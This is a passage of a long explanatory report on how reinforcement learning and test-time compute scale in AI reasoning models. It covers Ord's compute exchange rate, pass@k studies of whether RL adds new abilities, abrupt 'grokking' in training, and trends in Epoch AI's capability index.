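If b_RL and b_test are the gains from a tenfold increase in RL and test-time compute, multiplying RL compute by m is worth as much as multiplying test-time compute by m^(b_RL / b_test). If the ratio is one half, this is the square root of m, so ten times the RL compute is worth about 3.2 times the test-time compute. Because the ratio is an exponent, small errors in reading the chart grow quickly. If the test-time slope is 27 points instead of 30, ten times the RL compute is worth about 4 times the test-time compute, and 10,000 times is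 worth about 280 times instead of 100.

Ord checked the rate against newer models. On OpenAI's charts of score against tokens, o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which is what the rate predicts for a tenfold increase in RL compute. o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which tests fixing software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord expects, but does not know, that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute. In both comparisons, the newer model may also have had better pretraining or a better recipe, in which case less of the token saving came from RL compute.

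### A millionfold for one GPT step

Ord then asks how much RL compute would match one step in the GPT series. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. He cites Jones (2021) and Epoch AI for the estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute. It takes six tenfold increases in RL compute to match the effect of three in test-time compute, so one GPT-sized step through RL alone would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess. Dwarkesh Patel cited the figure in December 2025 as a reason for pessimism about scaling RL.

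The estimate changes a great deal with modest changes to its inputs:

| Assumptions | RL compute needed for one GPT-sized step |
|---|---|
| Ord's: 1,000× test-time compute per step, RL line half as steep | 1,000,000× |
| Slopes exactly as he read them (16.5 and 30 points) | about 280,000× |
| Test-time slope of 27 points | about 80,000× |
| Only 100× test-time compute per step, RL line half as steep | 10,000× |

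The conversion from training to test-time compute is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Jones's estimate is three years older than o1, and neither estimate comes from the charts used for the other half. Another problem is that people judged the steps between GPT models by a broad range of abilities, while the slopes come from one mathematics exam.

The calculation also assumes that the RL line stays straight for another six tenfold increases in compute, but o3 had already reached 88% on the AIME after four such increases. It also assumes a fixed slope, although in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments the slope rose with more pretraining. One researcher guessed in reply to Ord's essay that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, rather than three times. If so, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, which is still very expensive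 but only a hundredth to a thousandth of Ord's figure.

### What a model learns from each FLOP

Ord connects the shallow slope to how little information RL provides. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

In pretraining, the model is given the right answer to every prediction, whereas in RL it learns only whether a whole attempt, often thousands of tokens long, was right. That result provides at most one bit of information, which requires success and failure to be equally likely. It provides about 0.47 bits on average if the model succeeds 90% of the time, and only about 0.08 at 99%. If, for illustration, each token of pretraining text provides one bit, a 10,000-token attempt provides at most a ten-thousandth as much per token. RL also takes more compute per token.

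But if RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same amount, its line would sit four tenfold increases further to the right and rise just as steeply. When a reader raised this objection, Ord accepted that his explanation does not quite fit. The slope becomes shallower only if the information per FLOP keeps shrinking as training goes on.

This can happen when answers get longer during training. When DeepSeek trained R1, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of steps then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. Cheng and colleagues' run had a milder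 version of the same effect.

If this is the main cause, the shallow slope is partly a result of developers' choices. A developer can limit answer length during training, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Harder and more varied problems would also help by keeping success rates away from 100% and reducing overfitting. While RL compute was cheap, buying more of it was easier than writing more problems. As compute costs grow, spending on problems should become more attractive, and the slope may recover somewhat. Epoch AI doubts that this will be easy, because the supply of suitable problems is limited and developers may struggle to write or generate enough diverse ones.

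Bits of information are also a poor measure of ability. RL supplied only a tiny share of the information that went into o3, yet o3 is far better than GPT-4o at mathematics.

### The bill for each tenfold increase

How much a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute depends on how large RL already is compared with pretraining. In the table, pretraining compute is 1 unit, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 16 points, as on OpenAI's charts.

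| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the row above | Extra compute per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× | 0.006 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× | 0.06 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× | 0.6 |

The score rises by the same amount in each row, but the extra compute needed for that gain grows from 9% of a pretraining run in the second row to nine pretraining runs in the last. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would bring total compute to 101 units, 9.2 times the total in the last row. Beyond that, total compute grows almost as fast as RL compute.

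Ord uses the step from 1.01 to 1.1 to illustrate o1 and o3. OpenAI would have paid 9% more for training and gained as much as if every user's query had used three times as many tokens. He estimates that by October 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He writes that another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million. The table's arithmetic gives a factor of about 500,000, since RL is only half of the starting total, but nobody could afford either increase.

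Whether more RL or longer thinking takes less compute depends on how much people use the model. Let D be all the compute that users will consume over the model's lifetime, again in units of one pretraining run. If RL compute already equals pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL takes 9 extra units. Getting the same gain from 3.2 times longer thinking takes an extra 2.2 × D, so RL takes less compute if D is more than about 4. If RL compute is already ten times pretraining compute, that threshold rises to about 42.

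Ord notes that the leading developers spend more on running their models than on training them. So for a very popular model, a 5.5-fold increase in the training bill could still be cheaper than longer thinking, if the developer has enough chips. But the calculation understates the cost of RL, because a model with more RL training often writes longer answers, and the developer has to pay for those as well.

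### When RL catches up with pretraining

The best public sign that a company had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining is a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4. As Ord describes it, the chart shows the two at about the same size, but it has no numbers, so it supports only the claim that they were roughly equal. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point but had not quite reached it. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a tenfold increase in RL compute, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

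Ord illustrates how far away a GPT-sized step would be using the 200,000 GPUs that xAI used for Grok 4. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each of those GPUs with five data centres the size of the original, and a single training run would use five years of the world's electricity production.

In 2025, Epoch AI used growth rates to forecast when RL compute would catch up with total training compute. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 with ten times the compute, while total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit set by total training compute within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to fourfold a year.

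The forecast needs a starting point, and the available ones differ widely. Epoch AI put the largest training runs at more than 10^26 FLOP in total, and gathered these estimates for the RL stage:

- About 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $1 million, for DeepSeek-R1.
- About 10^23 FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of its pretraining compute.
- Under 10^20 FLOP for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute.

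Nvidia and Microsoft first fine-tuned their models on solutions written by other reasoning models, so we probably can't infer much from their RL stages about what OpenAI needed. 10^26 FLOP is about 170 times DeepSeek-R1's RL compute, a gap of 2.2 tenfold increases. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and total compute fourfold a year, the gap closes in about 11 months.

After that, progress would slow even if the line stayed straight. Growing RL compute tenfold every four months gives three tenfold increases a year, which would add 48 points on a test with OpenAI's AIME slope and enough room to improve. Growing it fourfold a year gives 0.6 of a tenfold increase, which would add about 10 points.

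Better recipes can make up part of the difference. A recipe that reaches the same score with a third of the compute is worth about as much as tripling compute, or half of a tenfold increase on a log scale, and costs only the research. A recipe that raises the ceiling, as some of Khatri and colleagues' changes did, can reach scores that the old recipe couldn't reach with any amount of compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that innovations in data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case progress need not slow when compute growth does. Nobody outside the companies can separate the contribution of these innovations from that of compute.

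### What longer thinking buys

If RL comes to need too much compute, longer thinking is the obvious alternative. Ord's exchange rate between the two relies on scores climbing from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. METR (2026), which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, notes that many published results claim roughly log-linear returns to test-time compute, but that returns sometimes follow a power law instead. Under a power law, a fixed percentage increase in compute gives a fixed percentage increase in the score, so the gain per tenfold is the wrong number to report.

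McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the returns to larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, giving each model five tries at every problem with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers per try. When the working text grew too long, the system replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table compares the usual token budget for each test with the largest one they used, and the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

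| Test | Usual and largest budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench, tasks at a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
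| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

None of these gains is close to 30 points per tenfold increase. The averages are also uncertain. For FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of ±11 points and used only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points. The Terminal-Bench figure is extrapolated from a very small increase in tokens.

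These numbers are consistent with Ord's reading of AIME, because the usual budgets in the table may already lie beyond the steep part of each curve. But his exchange rate has to be recalculated for each test. On SWE-Bench Pro, tripling the tokens would add about half a point near the top of the tested range, so a tenfold increase in RL compute would help more if it added even one point.

The scoring also overstates the benefit of longer thinking. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was right, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or last answer from models that received no feedback, solve rates dropped on most of the tests.

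### Dividing the credit between RL and thinking time

A reasoning model beats its base model partly because RL improved it and partly because it thinks for longer. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) separates the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its base model. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used and measured how far below that line the base model scored at the same number of tokens. He attributed that gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

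| Test | Gain at equal length (RL) | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, hard school mathematics | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier split the gains about equally between RL and longer thinking, by comparing the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking was turned off. Ord points out that even then, the reasoning model's answers were about twice as long as the base model's, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from length. His own split assumes a straight line, which is doubtful near scores of 0% and 100%, but fitting S-curves instead still left RL with a clearly smaller share.

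The split between RL and longer thinking is harder to interpret than to calculate. Ord stresses that the longer thinking, about 30 times longer on MATH, helped only because RL had taught the model to use it. In the T1 experiments, the model without RL gained almost nothing from extra length. If RL and length each do little without the other, the gain can't be meaningfully divided between them.

Ord's exchange rate between RL and longer thinking holds only for scores that both can reach. Readers of his essay asked whether the purely pretrained version of Grok 4, with something like 10,000 times less RL, would match the finished model if it could think for 100 times longer. The rate implies that it would, but almost nobody expects that. METR sees some reason to believe that new models typically reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached however much was spent. McFadyen and colleagues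 found that newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving towards 10 million tokens.

The newer models also differ from the older ones in pretraining and recipe, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL compute. Still, it is a good reason not to read the exchange rate as a recommendation to choose longer thinking over more RL. Once a model's score stops rising with more thinking tokens, only a better model can score higher.

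### Larger problems and the cost per use

Problem size helps to explain why a better model can do what extra attempts cannot. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The tasks were simple ones of adjustable size, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the size n of the problem. Leaving out adjustments for very small and very large problems, it is:

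p(n) ≈ e^(−n/ν)

Here ν is the size at which the chance has fallen to about 37%. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by only about 1.6.

With this formula, a model needs about e^(n/ν) independent attempts to succeed once. In k attempts, it can add up about ν × ln k numbers, so every tenfold increase in attempts adds 2.3 × ν numbers, a log-linear return on test-time compute. For the smallest model, that is about 61 more numbers. The largest model can add up 364 numbers in about one attempt in three, but the smallest would need nearly a million attempts, if the exponential holds for sums that long. Laber and colleagues varied model size, not RL compute or thinking time, and used small models on toy tasks, so their results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it for frontier models.

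Larger problems also needed longer answers. When the task was to pick out one element of a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers 43% to 48% longer. Larger models did not give systematically shorter answers than smaller ones.

Some of the growth in test-time compute reflects harder work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from growth in the compute used on the same task. In the first case, the model takes on tasks that would take a person longer, so a 30-fold increase in cost may be affordable because the work is worth more. In the second, the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge, and eventually the model becomes more expensive than the person. Ord's 30-fold figure belongs to the second case, because he compared models on identical test questions.

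His worry about cost therefore applies most to everyday use. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription pays about 67 cents a day, and a thousandfold increase in thinking time on the same questions would raise that to about $670. Companies that use models for long programming or research tasks may be willing to pay much more per query, particularly if the model couldn't attempt those tasks without RL.

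### Thinking for longer than in training

How much a model gains from longer thinking may depend on how long it thought during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes scaling up to the compute per task that the model used in training from scaling beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation. If a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning in training, a million tokens may bring no further gain. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had this limit. The abstract of *e3* reports that most existing reasoning models have it too, and presents one way to get past it, which is to train models to explore several approaches before they commit to an answer.

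A few unusually long training tasks would blur the boundary, so Tillman defines it with a threshold N, set so that tasks using at most N FLOP each account for 99% of the training compute. He then describes extrapolation by a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier curve predicted. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and has been gaining 30 points per tenfold increase, so the curve predicts 80% at 10 × N. The slope is 0.5 if the model reaches 65% and zero if it stays at 50%.

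Tillman thinks companies have only learned to extrapolate in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects extrapolation to be easier where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or computer security. McFadyen and colleagues' results fit this. On 71 computer-security challenges, all ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, whereas on HealthBench every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

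But the fit is loose, because nobody outside the companies knows N for any of these models. A model still improving at 50 million tokens may be extrapolating far beyond its training, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that length. Training at that length costs much more, because the developer pays for the long thinking on every RL attempt. Answers also get longer as RL continues, which is one reason the RL line looked so shallow. If the model extrapolates, the developer can train on shorter tasks, and only the users who need long thinking pay for it.

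## Does RL add new abilities suddenly, or make existing ones more reliable?

RL mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. It can also produce abilities that are new for practical purposes, on problems the starting model almost never solves. In a few experiments, these abilities appeared abruptly after hundreds of training steps with almost no progress. A score averaged over hundreds of problems can rise smoothly whether RL is making existing abilities more reliable or suddenly adding new ones.

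### What the starting model can do with many attempts

If RL teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model can't solve however often it tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k at large k. They compared open models before and after RL on six mathematics, three coding and two visual reasoning tests. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and several research groups trained them with different RL recipes.

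With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems than the starting models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them on every test. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Even an RL-trained model that led by nearly 30% with one attempt eventually fell behind.

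The same thing happened within a single training run on 2,000 mathematics problems, where pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. This may be partly because the model made only 8 attempts at each problem per step. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 8 attempts is only about 8%. When all 8 fail, updates from other problems may make the rare solution even rarer. With 32 attempts, the chance of a success rises to about 28%. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 attempts improved pass@k slightly, but the starting model still scored higher.

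Lucky guesses complicate such comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is much harder in coding, where a program must pass every test, and the coding results followed the same pattern.

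*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test with the same outcome. The researchers picked 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved all 29 at least once. About a quarter of its attempts succeeded, so RL had made an occasional success dependable. Much of the gain from short RL training came from better answer formatting. But another 2,000 training steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a lenient score, which the researchers consider a modest real gain in reasoning.

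Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what current RL can achieve. Their strongest evidence comes from pass@k. They also found that the starting model was fairly likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. They leave open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the starting model.

### Longer training on more varied problems

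Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), where prolonged RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues traced this result to puzzles laid out in letters on a grid, which the starting model did badly on.

In a separate report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the Nvidia team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours, roughly as long, relative to its size, as Khatri and colleagues' 100,000-hour run. The training set had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Scores rose by about 15% in mathematics, 14% in coding and 55% on logic puzzles.

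These are scores for single attempts and average rewards, so they don't show whether the range of solvable problems grew. Part of the large gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in the wrong format even for simple arithmetic, and RL easily corrected that. On harder kinds of puzzles, the model often made no meaningful progress.

The training took eight consecutive runs. The researchers reset parts of the training process when scores collapsed or stalled, and along the way they added data, changed rewards and allowed longer answers. Extending the first run without these changes caused a sharp drop on a set of programming problems. So the model received many fixes as well as more RL, and the short runs that Yue and colleagues studied did not have those fixes.

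The two groups' models also had different training before RL. Most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had only been pretrained, whereas the Nvidia model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of imitation widens the range of problems a model can solve, even when it gets many attempts at each one.

Model size may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k curves before and after RL cross on the AIME, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At 32 billion parameters, the RL-trained model stayed ahead throughout. But Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed at 32 billion parameters too, so size alone does not determine whether they cross. The cross-domain paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to the settings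 that control how varied a model's attempts are.

### Where RL widens the range

Much of the disagreement comes from testing on different problems, as *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* shows with small models and synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on problems of various lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 whenever the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered.

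The researchers also varied how much of the pretraining data put the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple problems in the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not carry the skill over. At 1%, RL carried it over even to the hardest problems, which had 20 operations.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the Qwen3-14B model that they trained on mathematics.

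| Test | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@1024 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16% to 33% | 90% to 83% |
| BoxNet, a task from a collection of logic puzzles | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34% to 51% |

On the AIME, the starting model could already reach nearly every answer, so RL had little room to add coverage. On BoxNet, the starting model solved only a third of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each. It was also hard to predict from the training recipe whether scores would rise or fall. When a Gemma model was given the same mathematics training, its pass@1024 on BoxNet rose but its pass@1 fell. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of its change on a set of programming contests.

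Cheng and colleagues prove, within their model of training, that pass@N, the chance of solving a problem at least once in N attempts, depends mainly on problems with success rates around 1 in N. Suppose RL raises a problem's success rate from 0.01% to 0.5%. Pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@1,024 goes from about 10% to over 99%. Lowering the rate from 0.5% to 0.01% has the opposite effect. The set of problems a model solves in many attempts can therefore grow or shrink without the model gaining or losing any strategy.

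### New strategies or buried ones

Cheng and colleagues tested whether RL changes the strategies themselves by comparing Qwen's solutions to 240 questions from six tests, with 16 responses per question before RL and 16 after. A language model identified the approach used in each response and grouped similar approaches. The RL-trained model used fewer approaches per question, but 12.7% of its responses used one that did not appear in the starting model's 16 responses to the same question.

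That figure is weaker evidence of new abilities than it looks. An approach that the starting model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses about 44% of the time, so a second batch of 16 responses from the starting model would also contain some approaches missing from the first. On one coding question about patterns in text, all 16 of the starting model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL-trained model's responses used binary search, a much faster method. But the starting model used binary search on another question in the study, so RL probably made it apply a method it already knew in a new setting.

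Shen and colleagues calculated the probability that their small chess models gave to every legal move before and during RL, using 128 samples of reasoning for each position. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models.

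If the starting model has a 5% chance of making the right move in a puzzle, it can already find that move, since it will do so at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time. If a solution needs three such moves in a row, the model finds all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If RL raises the chance of each move to 50%, the model succeeds once in eight attempts. RL has made steps the model could already take more reliable, but for people using the model, the complete solution is new.

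The dispute is therefore partly about degree. RL clearly can turn a success rate too small to measure into a useful one, whether or not we call that a new ability. Its gains have limits, though. The chess models learned to consider more and better candidate moves, but they still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

### Abilities that arrive after a long wait

Sun and colleagues looked for cases where the starting model's success rate was practically zero. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining.

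One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. That puts its average success rate below roughly 0.02%. Sun and colleagues then tried three ways of training it on 742 similar puzzles:

- With a reward only for complete solutions, the model never improved, because every attempt scored zero.
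- With partial credit for the share of test cases a factory handled correctly, the partial score rose for about 100 steps and stalled. Complete solutions stayed below 0.01%.
- With partial credit first and then the all-or-nothing reward, the model stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term researchers had used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to generalise. The shape also resembles the one Cheng and colleagues' training equation predicts for a problem with a low starting chance of success.

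But a flat stretch does not always end in success. On a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit rose a little and stalled in the same way, and the model never produced a complete solution. Earlier training also mattered, since pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model to master the target family, while number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty left it at a low score. Nobody could have predicted from the flat stretch alone which runs would succeed.

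In a second experiment, performance jumped on several kinds of problem at once. The model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with 1,000 problems in each of six families, such as rotating boxes or several balls. After a long stretch near zero, the overall success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. The model then also solved 60% to 70% of problems for most combinations of two skills it had practised separately. It still scored near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as finding starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly.

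These experiments show that abrupt learning is possible in RL, but not how common it is in large training runs. The model was small, the problems were narrow and artificial, and in Manufactoria the jump happened only because the researchers designed a suitable first stage.

### An older argument about metrics

Researchers had a similar debate about pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared when answers got partial credit.

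If an answer needs ten correct steps and each is right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, the whole answer is right about 35% of the time, and at 98%, about 82%. A steady gain in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden gain in the accuracy of complete answers.

Sun and colleagues also measured complete solutions, so the same effect may account for some of the steepness of their curves. But the partial score did little to predict the jump, because it rose and stalled both on the family that the model later mastered and on the one it never learned. When a program has to work, the complete solution is what matters, so the jump would still be important under a different metric.

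### When the thinking changes abruptly

Meta uses the term "phase transition" for another kind of sudden change, in which Muse Spark's reasoning shortened under a penalty on long thinking and later lengthened again. The model solved problems with far fewer tokens while its reasoning was short, and it became stronger once its solutions lengthened.

The amount of test-time compute the model needed fell abruptly. For a user with a fixed token allowance, that is a real and sudden improvement, but it may not appear in a plot of accuracy against RL steps. Meta gives no token counts in its text, so the size of the change is unclear.

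*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a related case, in which the researchers limited the length of answers instead of penalising it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens first got worse while it learned to shorten its reasoning, and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. When the researchers raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, average answers grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps and AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 55% to 62%, after which both levelled off. A line fitted to the steps before the change would not have predicted this gain, although anyone who knew about the new limit had reason to expect one.

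### What a smooth average can hide

A model can gain a single skill abruptly without a visible change in its average score. If 20 of Khatri and colleagues' 1,000 held-out problems belonged to one family, the model could go from solving none of them to solving all of them, and the average would rise by only 2 percentage points, no more than the error margin.

Sun and colleagues point out that mixing problems also delays learning on the hardest families, because the model practises each one less often. If they used their usual 48 problems per step, each Manufactoria puzzle came up about once every 15 steps. In Khatri and colleagues' set of about 53,000 problems, the same puzzles would get about a seventieth as much practice per step. If the family needed the same number of attempts, the 450 flat steps would become about 32,000, more than four times the length of Khatri and colleagues' longest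 run. This is only a rough guide, because practice on related problems could shorten the wait a great deal. But the estimate shows how a curve could be smooth partly because the model has not yet learned the hardest skills.

The arithmetic experiments suggest why a model would gain skills at different times. RL extended the model's abilities most reliably through problems just beyond what it could already do, and as a model improves, harder problems come within that range. Models then tend to learn skills one after another, so the average score rises steadily even if each skill is learned quickly, as in the threshold model. The bouncing-ball result is an exception. Its six families probably depend on the same code for handling collisions, so the model learned them together and the average jumped.

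A smooth average is therefore good evidence that the skills in a test arrive at different times, but very weak evidence that each one arrives gradually. It isn't evidence of hidden jumps either. Many of the gains in these studies came on problems that the starting model already solved in a fair share of attempts, and RL raises the success rate on such problems without a long delay. To distinguish new abilities from improved reliability, Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a strong starting model fails in every one of many attempts.

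## Did capability progress jump when developers turned to RL?

Broad measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time developers started training reasoning models with RL. On Epoch AI's index, leading models' scores rose about 3 points a year between March 2023 and June 2024, about 25 points a year over the next six months, and about 14 points a year from then until September 2026. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026 suggest that better pretraining contributed little to the early part of this rise. Scores on some individual tests have climbed far more abruptly than the index, while AI companies' records of their own research work suggest slower improvement.

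### The record on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table's scores for the first three models come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

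| Period | Change in ECI | Length | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 125.8 to 130.0 | 15 months | 3 points a year |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 2024) | 130.0 to 142.3 | 6 months | 25 points a year |
| o1 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 142.3 to 166 | 20 months | 14 points a year |

Epoch has changed its method over time. The latest version uses a statistical model that, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), gives better-justified margins of error. The pace since o1 is therefore based on scores from two editions. Using the scores from other editions, 142.7 for o1 or 167 for Astra, changes that pace by only about half a point a year.

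Models released after Astra haven't changed this. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with Astra for first, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166.

The contrast between the first two periods is less certain than the table suggests. Epoch's margin of error for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the true pace before June 2024 could have been anywhere from slightly negative to 12 points a year. The margin for o1 is much narrower and implies 20 to 28 points a year for the following six months. The speed-up is therefore probably real, but it is unclear whether the pace doubled or rose eightfold.

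The spike in late 2024 is also smaller if the dividing line is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated a month earlier, scored 132.3 in Epoch's table, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not hold the record. Progress was about 5 points a year before Gemini 1.5 Pro and 18 points a year between it and o1, which is much closer to the 14 points a year since o1.

Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This change is smaller than the table's because Epoch compared two-year periods, and the earlier period includes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step added about 7 points in a year, so progress in the months after GPT-4 was slow even for that period.

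Epoch also reports that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so reasoning models can't have caused a break at exactly that point. But the date is estimated from a handful of record-setting models and could easily be off by several months. Or RL may have improved models before they wrote long chains of thought. A contributor to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering, which led people to suspect RL, and that it kept up well with o1 on such tasks.

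### A step and a faster pace

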